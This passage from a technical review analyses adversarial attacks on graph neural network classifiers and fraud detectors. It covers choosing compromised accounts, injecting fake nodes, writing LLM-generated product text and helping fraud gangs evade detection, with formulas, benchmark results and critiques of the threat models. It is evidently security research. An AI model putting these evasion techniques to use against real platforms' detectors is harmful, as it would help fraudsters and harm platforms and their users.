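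$$\delta_i=\sum_{j}\bar a^{\top}\rho\,[M^L]_{ji}\,W\epsilon=\underbrace{\rho\,\bar a^{\top}W\epsilon}_{\kappa}\ \sum_{j}[M^L]_{ji}.$$

Everything the attacker cannot see is in $\kappa$, which is the same for every node. The remaining sum is that of column $i$ of $M^L$, which the attacker can compute from the links alone. If $\kappa$ is positive, the accounts with the largest column sums do the most harm.

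That condition matters because the sign of $\kappa$ depends on $\epsilon$, and an attacker who changes the features in the wrong direction would improve the predictions. Under the same assumptions, $\kappa$ is also zero for any classifier that predicts each label exactly as often as it occurs. The formula is therefore a rule of thumb for ranking accounts, and it has to be tested in experiments.

### A path of three accounts

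Take three nodes in a row, with node 2 linked to nodes 1 and 3, and a model with one layer. Including the link from each node to itself, the matrix is

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}1/2&1/2&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3\\0&1/2&1/2\end{bmatrix}.$$

The column sums are $5/6$, $4/3$ and $5/6$. Node 2 has 1.6 times the expected effect of either end node, because it supplies half of each end node's average and a third of its own. Node 1 supplies half of its own average, a third of node 2's and none of node 3's.

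With a degree limit of $m=2$, the attacker may not use node 2, because $d_2=3$. An attacker with one account must then use an end node, and its expected effect falls from $4/3$ to $5/6$, a loss of 37.5%. With two accounts the loss is smaller, from $13/6$ to $10/6$, or 23%. The limit isn't used in the derivation and only removes nodes from the ranked list. Node 2 can still be affected through its neighbours, since a change to node 1 enters node 2's average.

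With one layer, a node's column sum is the total of $1/d_j$ over itself and its neighbours, so an account is most useful to the attacker when it has many neighbours with few other links. On a marketplace, this is a buyer who has reviewed dozens of tiny shops. The degree limit removes some of these accounts, but a buyer with links to five tiny shops can still outrank one with links to eight popular shops.

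### Why the loss rises while the mistakes level off

Ma and colleagues tested this ranking, which they call RWCS, on a GCN trained on Citeseer. When they made the feature change stronger, the loss rose almost linearly, as the formula predicts, but the accuracy soon stopped falling.

The derivation shows part of the reason. The loss is zero for a node the model labels correctly, and a small enough change leaves it at zero. To a first approximation, then, the predicted rise in loss comes entirely from nodes the model already mislabels, and increasing the loss on those nodes adds no mistakes.

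Ma and colleagues' own explanation is that the top-ranked accounts overlap. Suppose account 1 alone can make the model mislabel nodes a, b, c and d, account 2 can do so for a, b and c, and account 3 for e and f. An attacker who picks the two accounts with the widest reach takes 1 and 2 and causes four mistakes. Accounts 1 and 3 would have caused six. If $e(i)$ is the set of nodes that account $i$ can flip by itself, and no flip needs two accounts together, the number of new mistakes is

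$$\Big|\bigcup_{i\in S}e(i)\Big|.$$

Such functions are called submodular. Adding an account to a set gains no more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first. The best set is hard to compute, but picking the account with the largest gain at each step gives a result within a constant factor of the best. Ma and colleagues prove that the real misclassification rate is close to submodular if the feature change is strong enough for single accounts to flip most of the vulnerable nodes.

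Their corrected method, GC-RWCS, follows this greedy approach. It computes $M^4$ and, for each target node, marks the 30 accounts with the most influence on it. An account's score is the number of targets for which it is marked. The method picks the permitted account with the highest score, removes that account's direct neighbours from the candidates, and deletes every target for which the account was marked, on the assumption that the model will now mislabel those targets. It then recounts the scores and repeats until it has $r$ accounts. In the Citeseer test, GC-RWCS raised the loss least of all the methods but, once the feature change was strong enough, lowered the accuracy most.

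### Results with 1% of the nodes

The main experiments use three citation networks and let the attacker change 1% of the nodes, which is 27 papers on Cora and 197 on Pubmed. In each chosen paper, the attack changes 2% of the features. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, when the attacker cannot change the 10% of nodes with the most links. The jumping knowledge network, or JK-Net, is a GNN that combines the outputs of all its layers at the end, and the version shown joins them into one long vector.

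| Accounts chosen by | Cora, GCN | Cora, JK-Net | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, JK-Net | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, JK-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Chance | 81.3 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 60.8 | 82.0 | 75.9 |
| Number of links | 78.2 | 60.7 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 78.9 | 63.4 |
| RWCS | 79.5 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 60.8 | 79.8 | 70.7 |
| GC-RWCS | 78.5 | 52.7 | 65.1 | 46.6 | 77.3 | 62.1 |

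On Cora, the JK-Net's accuracy falls by 33.5 percentage points and the GCN's by only 7.1. If the same rates hold across the whole graph, each altered paper makes the JK-Net mislabel about 34 more papers and the GCN about seven more. Against the GCN, the greedy method does no better than choosing the permitted papers with the most links. The uncorrected ranking does even worse. Against the JK-Net on Cora, it does less damage than choosing papers at random, so the column sum alone is a poor guide there.

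The attack was weaker against the GCN, probably partly because the GCN had only two layers. The JK-Net had seven, more than most successful models, so an altered paper could affect far more nodes. Depth cannot be the whole explanation, because a graph attention network (GAT) with only two layers fell about as far in the follow-up work as the GAT in the original experiments, which fell from 87.8% to 58.1% on Cora. A GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour from the features of both nodes. Altered features can therefore change its weights as well as its inputs, which may make it easier to mislead.

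Tightening the degree limit to exclude the top 30% of nodes weakened the attack, but it still lowered accuracy on Cora to 59.1% for the JK-Net and 80.7% for the GCN. Ma and colleagues report no run without a limit, so their results don't show how much excluding the top 10% weakens the attack.

### How restricted this attacker really is

Ma and colleagues describe their setting as by far the most restricted and practical to date. It does limit the attacker's access to the model's parameters and predictions and to celebrity accounts, but the attacker still has several advantages.

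The attacker sees every link in the graph. The matrix $M^4$ depends on links up to four steps from an account, and on a marketplace these could include purchases, which are not normally public.

The feature change is a greater problem. In principle, the attacker designs $\epsilon$ from general knowledge of the task. Ma and colleagues did not know what the individual features in their data meant, so they simulated this knowledge with the model under attack. They averaged its gradients over all nodes, took the 2% of features with the largest averages, and moved each by a fixed amount in the direction that increased the loss:

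$$\epsilon_d=\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial X_{id}}\Big).$$

Computing the gradients requires the model's parameters and the true labels, which the attacker is not supposed to have. Ma and colleagues reply that the method uses only a short list of features and a direction for each, which an expert could usually supply. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), one reviewer objected that the method was "not truly black-box".

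A smaller test in the appendix avoids the problem by assuming that the attacker knows a couple of the most important features but nothing about the trained model. Ma and colleagues ran it on two artificial graphs of 3,000 nodes with ten features each. On the first graph, the greedy method lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 74.0%, compared with 79.3% when the attacker chose nodes at random. On the second, it lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 77.5%, almost the same as choosing nodes by their number of links. The attack can therefore do some of its damage without gradients, at least on data where two or three features carry much of the information.

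The NeurIPS meta-review of the accepted paper called the 1% share unrealistic. On Cora this is 27 papers, but on a marketplace with ten million accounts it would be 100,000 accounts, and the attacker would have to pay for each.

The attacker also has the advantage of choosing its accounts from about 90% of the graph. This received less attention, although another reviewer complained that the paper does not discuss how the set of accessible accounts comes about. Under the controlled-node rule, the attacker must work with a given set of accounts. Somebody who buys stolen passwords gets whichever accounts the seller has, and these are unlikely to be the 27 best-placed ones in the network. The row for random choice is probably the better estimate for such an attacker. The losses there are 4.3 points for the GCN on Cora and 17.4 for the JK-Net, a little over half of what the greedy method achieved.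 Even these figures may overstate the damage if the accounts for sale have fewer links than average.

### Choosing accounts as an influence problem

The greedy correction rests on heuristics, such as the 30 marks per target and the removal of neighbours. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, derive a simpler method by asking when exactly a node's label flips. Under the same assumption about open paths, the scores change in proportion to the influence that the chosen accounts have on the node. The model mislabels node $j$ when

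$$\sum_{i\in S}[M^L]_{ji}>\theta_j,\qquad \theta_j=\frac{H_{jy}-H_{jk}}{(W_k-W_y)^{\top}\epsilon}.$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $k$ is the label with the highest score after the attack, and $W_k$ and $W_y$ are the corresponding rows of $W$, which now includes the factor $\rho$. The numerator is the model's margin on node $j$ before the attack, and the denominator measures how strongly the feature change favours $k$ over $y$. If the margin is 0.6 and the denominator is 4, the threshold is 0.15. Two accounts with influences of 0.10 and 0.08 would together change the node's predicted label, though neither could do so alone.

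This has the form of a known problem in the study of social networks, called influence maximisation. A campaigner picks a few people to persuade first, everybody else joins once enough of their contacts have, and the aim is to end up with as many people as possible. Finding the best starting group is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. In addition, the attacker doesn't know the thresholds, because they depend on the model. Ma, Deng and Mei therefore treat them as random. If the thresholds are uniformly distributed up to some value $a$, the attacker should maximise

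$$\sum_j\min\Big(\sum_{i\in S}[M^L]_{ji},\ a\Big).$$

Influence on a target stops counting once it reaches $a$, which is set at 0.01, so the attacker gains nothing by using more accounts to influence that target further. Without the cap, the formula reduces to the column sum from 2020. A second version assumes normally distributed thresholds. Both versions are submodular, so greedy selection again has an approximation guarantee. In an example with four communities, the better methods select accounts from all four.

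In the sequel, Ma and colleagues also fix a flaw in their black-box claim. They concede that the earlier perturbation used the victim model, and they now build it from 20 separate GCNs trained on different splits of the data. The attacker still needs labelled data to train these GCNs, but no longer needs the victim model.

At least one of the new methods beat every alternative in 17 of 18 comparisons, though often narrowly. With the top 10% of nodes excluded, the uniform version lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 68.8%, compared with 70.0% for GC-RWCS and 73.4% for choosing nodes by their number of links. These figures are much lower than those of 2020, more because the experimental conditions changed than because selection improved. GC-RWCS itself had left the same kind of model at 78.3% when Ma and colleagues reran it under the earlier conditions. The new experiments set the strength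 of the feature change, $\lambda$, to 10 instead of 1. If a feature records whether a word occurs in a paper, as 0 or 1, the attack changes it to a value such as 10 or −9, which no real paper could have.

### GAIM and changes tailored to each account

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GAIM*, a study from the payment company Visa's research arm, keep every feature within its permitted range and design a separate change for each account. The attacker first trains a linear surrogate on the graph, much like Nettack's. For each candidate account $i$ and each nearby node $j$, it then asks whether any permitted change to $i$ could make the surrogate prefer a wrong label $c$ to its current prediction $\hat c$. The best achievable margin is

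$$p(c,\hat c)=\big(H_{jc}-H_{j\hat c}\big)+\max_{\epsilon}\ \alpha_{ij}\sum_d\epsilon_d\,(w_{dc}-w_{d\hat c}),$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the influence of $i$ on $j$ and $w_{dc}$ is the weight of feature $d$ for label $c$. Each term of the sum can be maximised separately by moving the feature to its upper or lower bound. The attacker keeps the few features that contribute most, up to its budget. If $p$ is positive, account $i$ can flip node $j$.

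An account's score is the largest number of nearby nodes it can flip to the same wrong label. Yang and colleagues require a single label because changes that push nodes toward different labels can cancel out when combined. To avoid double counting, the method counts each node for only one account. The final edit to each account uses the features that recur most often across its targets.

By changing 2% of the features of 1% of the nodes, again excluding the best-connected tenth, GAIM lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 86.3% to 67.6%. When Yang and colleagues made the same change to every account instead of tailoring it, accuracy fell only to 77.7%, so an attacker limited to one uniform edit loses about half of the effect. Both the choice of accounts and the freedom to edit each one differently therefore matter.

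Yang and colleagues also reran the earlier methods and got results that conflict with those in the original papers. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of a two-layer GCN on Pubmed.

| Accounts chosen by | Ma and colleagues (2020) | Ma and colleagues (2021) | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Chance | 82.0 | 79.1 | 81.3 |
| Number of links | 78.9 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
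| GC-RWCS | 77.3 | 70.4 | 82.1 |
| Influence method, normal thresholds | – | 67.5 | 81.8 |
| GAIM | – | – | 61.1 |

In the 2024 rerun, both greedy methods did slightly less harm than random choice. A weaker feature change is unlikely to be the cause, because the results for random choice and for number of links are close to those of 2021. The models also have the same number of layers. Yang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and until someone does, the advantage of GC-RWCS and its successor over simple rules is uncertain. Choosing accounts by number of links did clear harm in all three studies. GAIM was not always the most damaging method. On Cora, the uniform influence method reduced a GAT's accuracy to 52.7%, while GAIM reduced it to 61.2%.

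GAIM is also fast enough for larger graphs, where Yang and colleagues reduced the share of attacked nodes to 0.1%. On Reddit, with 232,965 nodes, changing 233 of them lowered the GCN's accuracy from 94.1% to 73.1%. Yang and colleagues suspect the drop was this large because the features in that dataset are numbers without a fixed range, which let the attack move any of them to the lowest or highest value found anywhere in the data. On Flickr, a network of images, changing 0.1% of nodes lowered the GCN's accuracy from 51.9% to 44.5%.

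Two variants of GAIM have goals closer to what most fraudsters might want than general misclassification: one tries to make the model miss as many nodes with a chosen label as possible, and the other tries to make it assign a chosen label to as many nodes as possible. On a marketplace, the first could hide fraudulent accounts and the second could get a rival's customers flagged. The first worked better in the tests, because any wrong label counts as a success. However, none of the five graphs contains payments or reviews.

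### Whether account holders control features or links

All these attacks change features and leave the links alone. Xu, Lanier and colleagues (2024) defend this choice in *Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks*, arguing that users supply most of the data about themselves, whereas nobody outside the company can easily control which nodes and links are in its graph. In their example, a user in St. Petersburg who wants a classifier to place a comment in St. Louis can change the language, the time and the location tag.

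The argument is sound for profile text or a location tag, but weaker for features that the platform computes. Users also have more control over links than the argument implies, since anyone with an account can add some of their own.

The experiments of Xu and colleagues give the attacker far more knowledge and control than the example suggests. The attacker knows the whole model, and the evasion attack targets the nodes with the most links, which Ma and colleagues exclude. The attack also directly alters embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text, whereas a user can change only the text itself. In one dataset, two texts are linked if their embeddings are similar enough. A new text could gain or lose links when the operator rebuilt the graph, but the experiment keeps the links fixed.

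An attacker with a few hijacked buyer accounts would probably use them mainly to post reviews. Ma and colleagues' general description covers this, since it lets the attacker alter the attributes or edges of its chosen nodes, but their experiments alter only attributes. Nettack's influencer attack allowed both kinds of change, but against only one target at a time. The 2026 work on network intrusion detection is closer to how a real account operates, because its attacker can only open real connections from computers it controls.

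## Experiments in which the attacker adds new accounts

An attacker who holds no useful accounts can register some. Researchers call this a graph injection attack, and many consider it more practical than editing the existing graph because it leaves current accounts and links unchanged. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, point out that attackers usually can't manipulate other people's accounts on Twitter or Weibo, but they can open their own, follow people and comment on the same posts. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026), in *GRAPHTEXTACK*, add the examples of fake products in online shops and fraudulent papers in citation networks.

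These examples are better evidence that an attacker can add nodes than that the attacker can link them freely. Following a stranger on Twitter normally takes one click, but a friend request has to be accepted, and the author of a fraudulent paper can cite older papers but can't make them cite the fraudulent one. Most injection experiments leave out these restrictions and let the attacker link a new node to any existing node.

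### What the budget counts

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, limit the attacker in three ways. If the attacker adds $m$ nodes, and new node $u$ has $k_u$ links and features $X_{ui}$, then

$$m\le\Delta,\qquad 1\le k_u\le b,\qquad x_{\min}\le X_{ui}\le x_{\max}.$$

The bounds $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest values anywhere in the original feature table. They exclude absurd numbers, but they don't ensure that a new account could have the features it is given. On a marketplace, they would let an account registered this morning have the same account age and order count as the oldest account.

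Wang and colleagues use stricter rules for features. In their citation networks, a new paper must have as many words as the average existing paper and, much as in Nettack, it may contain a pair of words only if some real paper contains both. Their budget limits the total number of new links, including links between the new nodes, so the attacker can give one new node many links and another only one.

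### AFGSM and the direct link to the target

Wang and colleagues propose AFGSM, an attack meant to change the label of one target node. It uses the same linear surrogate as Nettack and adds the approximation that, in a large graph, a new node with a few links hardly changes how many links the existing nodes have. The target's score is then roughly linear in the new node's features and, once those are fixed, in its links, so the attacker no longer needs to search through combinations.

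To choose features, the attacker lists every word that the surrogate weights more heavily for the wrong label than for the right one. Each new node receives a random sample from this list, subject to the rules above. To choose links, the attacker calculates how much each possible link would help and takes the best ones. It then adds the next node and repeats the calculation for links. In a slower version, it also retrains the surrogate after each new node.

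In the main tests, the attacker could add ten nodes and 20 links to make the model misclassify a single target. Wang and colleagues chose 50 targets that their surrogate classified correctly and attacked each one separately. They retrained the victim model on the changed graph, so this is a poisoning attack. They also adapted Nettack and Metattack to add nodes instead of editing existing ones. The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN still labelled correctly.

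| | Citeseer | Cora | DBLP | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.2 | 92.8 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| New nodes with random links and features | 77.2 | 86.8 | 71.2 | 84.8 |
| Nettack, adapted | 24.8 | 32.4 | 26.8 | 15.2 |
| Metattack, adapted | 10.4 | 18.8 | – | – |
| AFGSM | 22.4 | 30.4 | 25.2 | 15.6 |
| AFGSM, surrogate retrained | 10.4 | 21.2 | 21.6 | 13.6 |

Metattack was too slow for the two larger graphs. On Cora, the adapted version still lowered the share of correct labels by 74 percentage points. Nettack's original direct attack, which could edit the target's existing links, lowered it by 89 points on a similar graph. The comparison is rough because the targets and budgets differ, but the attacker seems to lose surprisingly little when it cannot edit the existing graph.

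The budget helps to explain this. A paper in this version of Cora has about four links on average, so ten new nodes that all link to the target outnumber its real neighbours by more than two to one. The attack needs more accounts when the target has more links. On a graph of 149,177 Reddit posts, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker as many new links as the target already had and half as many new nodes, so a target with 60 links would face 30 new nodes. The attack lowered the share of correct labels from 86.0% to 57.2%, although the attacker chose only the links, not the features.

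Being able to choose features freely matters more here than it did for Nettack. The attack became much weaker when Wang and colleagues gave the new nodes features copied at random from the original graph and optimised only the links. An attacker who edits an existing paper can change only a few words without being noticed, but a new paper has no earlier version to compare it with.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker whose new nodes cannot link directly to the target. Their example was Facebook users who refuse friend requests from people with no mutual friends. The attack still misled the model in some cases, but it was "much less successful" than with direct links.

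The weights in a two-layer linear GCN show why. Suppose the target has three links and the attacker adds a node with a single link. If that link goes to the target, the new node's features enter the target's result with a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{5\cdot2}}\Big(\frac15+\frac12\Big)\approx0.22.$$

If the new account links instead to one of the target's neighbours, which then has three links, the weight is $\frac{1}{4\sqrt{4\cdot2}}\approx0.09$. With 99 links instead of three, the weight is about 0.004.

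On a marketplace where every link joins a buyer to a merchant, a fake buyer can attack an honest buyer only indirectly, and the attack will have little effect if the merchant they have both reviewed is popular.

### Why a new node can do more harm than an edited link

Chen and colleagues compare injection with editing under the same conditions. The attacker attacks after training and doesn't know the model, but may have the graph and the training labels, which it uses to train a surrogate model. They prove that, for a fixed linear GNN and an attacker who always finds the best changes, injection with an equal or smaller budget can do at least as much damage as editing.

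The proof converts an editing attack into an injection attack. Suppose the editing attacker adds a link between the target $u$ and a node $v$. The injecting attacker instead adds a new node $w$, links it to both $u$ and $v$, and chooses $w$'s features so that the model's prediction for $u$ is the same as after the edit. The injecting attacker can then change $w$'s features further and make the prediction worse.

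A simpler, one-layer model illustrates why adding an account can do more than adding a link. Each account has a score for how strongly its features favour "fraudulent" over "genuine", and the model averages the scores of a node and its neighbours, predicting "fraudulent" if the result is above zero. An honest merchant and its three reviewers each score −1, so the average is −1 and the model predicts "genuine". An attacker who can edit links connects the merchant to the most suspicious account on the platform, which scores 2. The average rises to $(-4+2)/5=-0.4$, and the label stays the same. A new account could copy that account's features and have the same effect, but it could also combine the worst value of every feature, which no real account does, and score 6. The average would then be $(-4+6)/5=0.4$, and the model would predict "fraudulent".

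The theorem gives both attackers an equal budget but counts their changes differently. Each changed link or feature counts as one unit for the editing attacker, while a whole new node, including its features and up to $b$ links, counts as one unit for the injecting attacker. In the construction above, a new account with two links replaces a single edited link. The theorem shows how much damage the freedom to design an account can add, but it doesn't show that causing this damage takes fewer resources.

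### How similarity checks undo the gain

The extra harm comes from making the new node $w$ unlike its neighbours. Chen and colleagues measure likeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for feature lists that point in the same direction and −1 for those that point in opposite directions. They prove that if the attacker updates $w$'s features by following the gradient, the similarity between $w$ and the target never rises. After the attack, the target resembles its neighbours less than it would after the corresponding edit.

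An operator can exploit the injected nodes' dissimilarity to their targets by ignoring links between dissimilar nodes. Chen and colleagues analyse a defence that removes every link whose similarity is no higher than that of the least similar linked pair in the original graph. For attacks built by the construction above, and under simplified assumptions about the features, they prove that injection then does no more harm than editing. The editing attacker has to use real nodes, and some of these are similar enough to the target for the defence to keep the link. The injecting attacker has made its new nodes less similar to the target, so the defence removes their links.

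GNNGuard, the defended model from the 2026 benchmark, works on the same principle. In Chen and colleagues' tests, injection did little or no damage to such models, but editing still caused them to misclassify some nodes.

Chen and colleagues then change the attack. Let $h_u$ be the cosine similarity between new node $u$ and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features. The attacker now minimises

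$$\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(G')-\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{u\ \text{new}}h_u,$$

where a lower $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ means more damage and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about blending in. They call this the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO). In the one-layer example, the attacker would give up the account that scores 6 and look for one that resembles the merchant's other reviewers but still pulls the average the wrong way.

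The next table shows the highest accuracy, in percent, that any similarity-based defence achieved when the attacker tried to cause as many errors as possible. TDGIA is an earlier injection attack that uses simple rules to find vulnerable nodes. ATDGIA is a variant by Chen and colleagues that stops attacking a target once the model has mislabelled it. Computers is a network of products that customers buy together, and Arxiv is a citation network.

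| | Cora | Citeseer | Computers | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.7 | 74.9 | 93.2 | 70.8 |
| TDGIA | 83.4 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 64.5 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 57.0 | 60.9 | 74.8 | 49.4 |
| ATDGIA with HAO | 42.2 | 61.1 | 80.9 | 45.6 |
| Neural network that ignores links | 61.8 | 65.6 | 84.1 | 52.5 |

TDGIA lowers the best defence's accuracy on Cora by 2.3 percentage points without HAO and by almost 29 points with it. The larger loss leaves the defended model less accurate than a network that doesn't use the graph at all. The 2026 benchmark didn't include attacks of this kind, so its low figures for GNNGuard probably make that defence look more robust than it is.

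Raising $\lambda$ to make the new accounts blend in better also reduces the harm to an undefended GCN, so an attacker who doesn't know which defence the platform uses has to compromise. Chen and colleagues find that the compromise helps the attacker on average. Across all the models they tested on Cora, a basic gradient attack left a mean accuracy of 61.1% without HAO and 56.6% with it.

Other defences held up better. Chen and colleagues combined robust models with layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, and with adversarial training, in which the model is trained on slightly altered inputs. Against the most damaging attack in each case, the best of these models kept 75.3% accuracy on Cora, down from 87.3%, and 84.6% on Computers, down from 93.3%.

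Chen and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that HAO helped on graphs where linked nodes tend to have different labels. They suggest that the models may still pick up a less direct kind of similarity in these graphs.

### Attacks with a partial view and few queries

Wang et al. and Chen et al. both assume that the attacker has enough data to train a good surrogate model. *Cluster Attack* assumes that the attacker sees only part of the graph and, instead of using a surrogate, queries the real model for its scores at most $K$ times in total.

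Each target receives one new link, and the attacker must choose which fake node it connects to. With 12 targets and three fake nodes, there are $3^{12}=531{,}441$ possible assignments, far too many to test by querying the model. *Cluster Attack* treats this as grouping the targets. For each target $v$, it estimates $a_v$, the features that would make a fake neighbour most harmful. It alters one feature at a time and keeps the change if the model's outputs show that it helped. When features can take any value, it instead estimates a gradient from several small random changes.

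Targets with similar values of $a_v$ are likely to be vulnerable to the same fake neighbour. A standard clustering method therefore sorts them into groups $C_1,C_2,\dots$ to minimise

$$\sum_i\sum_{v\in C_i}\lVert a_v-\bar a_i\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the average of $a_v$ in group $i$. Each group gets one fake node, which starts with the features $\bar a_i$, and the attacker spends its remaining queries on improving them. It also tries to keep the labels of the targets' neighbours unchanged, so that the attack causes fewer visible errors.

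Although $K$ is small, the queries are hard to obtain. To learn how the model reacts to a changed feature, the attacker must change a real account that has real links to the targets, wait for the platform to score the targets again, and read the scores. Platforms rarely show users the suspicion scores of other people's accounts. An attacker might notice that an account has lost its "trusted seller" badge, but this label contains much less information than a score.

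In *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (July 2026), the attacker adds one new node per target, a tenth as many as AFGSM's attacker used. The attacker knows neither the model nor its training data, and chooses the node's features and links using the answers to a limited number of queries.

Very few queries may be enough if the attacker has other advantages. *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) allows fewer than ten queries per target, and each returns only the predicted label. The attacker sees only each target's immediate neighbourhood. It trains a surrogate model on all its targets' neighbourhoods, designs the changes on that surrogate, and uses the queries only to check finished candidates.

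*Blackknife*, however, edits existing links instead of adding accounts. Its graphs contain several kinds of node, such as films, actors and directors, and the attacker swaps some of the target's links for others of the same kind. With three swaps, it misled a widely used model about 84% of papers in the ACM graph and 63% of films in the IMDB graph. These rates were 53 and 24 percentage points higher than those for three random swaps. The surrogate also learns from the targets' true labels. The study is evidence that an attacker can succeed with little feedback from the model, but only if it can change the target's own links.

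### Writing the text of a new account

Many injection attacks choose a new node's features directly. When the features are text embeddings, an attacker would need to find text that produces them, and there may be no readable text that does. In *Navigating the Black Box*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) use a large language model to write the text instead.

Their attacker knows the labels of a small set of nodes that the operator didn't use for training. This restriction matters, because Lyu and colleagues found that two earlier injection attacks became much less successful when their surrogates learned from different data than the target model. Their own method, ATAG-LLM, still trains a surrogate, but mainly to estimate which of the target's neighbours most influence its label. It then scores a candidate text for new node $a$ by its similarity to the target $o$ and those neighbours:

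$$s(o,a)=(1-\beta)\cos(x_o,x_a)+\beta\sum_{i}w_i\cos(x_i,x_a).$$

Here $x$ is a text's embedding, $w_i$ is the importance of neighbour $i$, and $\beta$ sets how much the neighbours count. The attacker gives the language model three kinds of prompt. The first is a request for a text unlike the target's. The second adds examples of suitable and unsuitable texts, and the third is an instruction to blend the suitable examples and use their keywords. All three restrict the text to the right subject, such as history books. The attacker runs several rounds and keeps the text with the lowest score.

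Choosing the lowest similarity seems to contradict the findings of Chen and colleagues, whose attack became stronger when new nodes resembled their neighbours. Lyu and colleagues found evidence for both positions. They first injected nodes with random features against a similarity-based defence, and the attack's success dropped sharply below a certain level of similarity. But when they copied texts from real items in the same graph, less similar texts worked better, even against that defence. Presumably two real descriptions of history books are always similar enough for the defence to keep the link between them, so the attacker can safely choose the least similar one.

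The tests use two sets of Amazon products, 41,551 history books and 8,886 fitness items. Lyu and colleagues report that their method gets better results than four other injection methods, two of which also write text. The threat model is realistic for the features, since any seller can list a book and write its description.

Sellers can't directly create links between products in these graphs, because two products are linked if customers often buy or view them together. To link a new book to a rival's bestseller, the attacker would need enough customers, real or fake, to buy or view both. One injected product could therefore require dozens of buyer accounts, which the budget doesn't include.

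Ma, Trivedi and Koutra also combine text with links, but they use a poisoning attack meant to lower the whole model's accuracy. They first tested simpler attacks on GNNs that use language-model embeddings. Attacks that altered only the text of existing nodes usually lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. An attacker who altered only links had to change more than 10% of them at random, or know the model's internals, to do similar damage.

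Their method, GRAPHTEXTACK, needs neither a surrogate nor gradients. It imitates evolution, as follows:

1. The attacker creates a population of random candidates, each consisting of a new node's links and a way of generating its text. The number of links follows the pattern in the original graph, so that the node doesn't stand out.
2. It queries the model and gives each candidate a fitness score, which rises with the disruption to the model's confidence and with the node's influence on the graph.
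3. It keeps the best candidates, combines pairs of them, and makes random changes to some of the results.
4. After several generations, it adds the best candidate to the graph and starts again with the next node.

Ma, Trivedi and Koutra found GRAPHTEXTACK more damaging than 12 alternatives in tests on five datasets and two models. They describe its queries as lightweight, which is true if the attacker can submit a hypothetical graph and read the predictions. But a deployed platform makes predictions only on its actual graph. With a population of 20 and ten generations, for example, the search for five new nodes would evaluate up to 1,000 candidates, and on a live site each candidate would have to be a real account with its own text and links. An attacker could avoid creating these accounts by searching on a copy of the system, but that copy would be a surrogate.

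### What these attackers still take for granted

None of these budgets allows for refused links or closed accounts. AFGSM's weaker results without a direct link give some idea of how much a refusal by the target would weaken the attack. Lyu and colleagues also allow attacks through a neighbour.

Account closures can disrupt every attack in this group, but especially poisoning attacks, because the new accounts must still exist when the operator next trains the model. If each of ten accounts independently has a 90% chance of lasting that long, the chance that all ten do is about 35%. The attacker can register spares, but getting each one past the platform's checks costs money, and a larger batch is easier to detect.

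The table lists what each attacker still needs.

| Attack | View of the graph and labels | Queries and features | Links that others must accept or create | How long the new accounts must survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFGSM, Wang and colleagues | Whole graph and training labels | No queries; chooses features directly | Links to the target, except in one test | Until the model has been retrained |
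| HAO, Chen and colleagues | Whole graph and training labels | No queries; any feature value within the overall range | Up to $b$ links per new node, to any node | Until the model scores the targets |
| *Cluster Attack* | Targets and their surroundings | At most $K$ queries for scores; chooses features directly | One link per target | Through all the queries |
| *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* | No access to the training data | Limited queries; chooses features within a budget | All links of the one new node | Through all the queries |
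| ATAG-LLM, Lyu and colleagues | Texts and links around the target, and a few labels | No queries during the search; writes real text | Joint purchases or views with the target or a neighbour | Until the model scores the target |
| GRAPHTEXTACK, Ma, Trivedi and Koutra | Existing nodes to which it can link | Many queries; generates text | As many links as an ordinary node has | Through the search and the next training run |

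## Experiments on fraud, review and payment networks

Few of the experiments described so far used graphs that contain fraud. Researchers have also attacked detectors on graphs of reviews, shared news, insurance claims and payments, modelling the attackers on people who cheat in those settings. These attackers usually have a more specific goal than causing a wrong label. A merchant who pays for fake reviews wants more revenue, and a money launderer wants the bank to overlook certain transfers.

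### Fraud gangs that add cover for their members

Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, observe that fraudsters increasingly work in groups. In their attack, MonTi, a gang that already has several fraudulent nodes in the graph adds new ones so that the old ones pass as honest.

The gang attacks a detector that is already trained. The gang has the original graph, some of the labels and a surrogate model, but cannot see the detector's parameters or outputs. Choi and colleagues call this black-box, although an attacker who sees the whole graph and some labels is closer to grey-box. They assume that the graph has only one kind of link and leave graphs with several kinds to future work.

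The experiments tested the attack on fake news articles, spam reviews from Yelp, and claims from an anonymous medical insurer. Each gang consisted of related fraudulent nodes, such as fake articles tweeted by the same user or fake reviews of one product in the same month. The insurer's experts helped group the claims.

| | GossipCop-S | YelpChi | LifeIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each node is | a news article | a review | an insurance claim |
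| Nodes | 16,488 | 45,900 | 122,792 |
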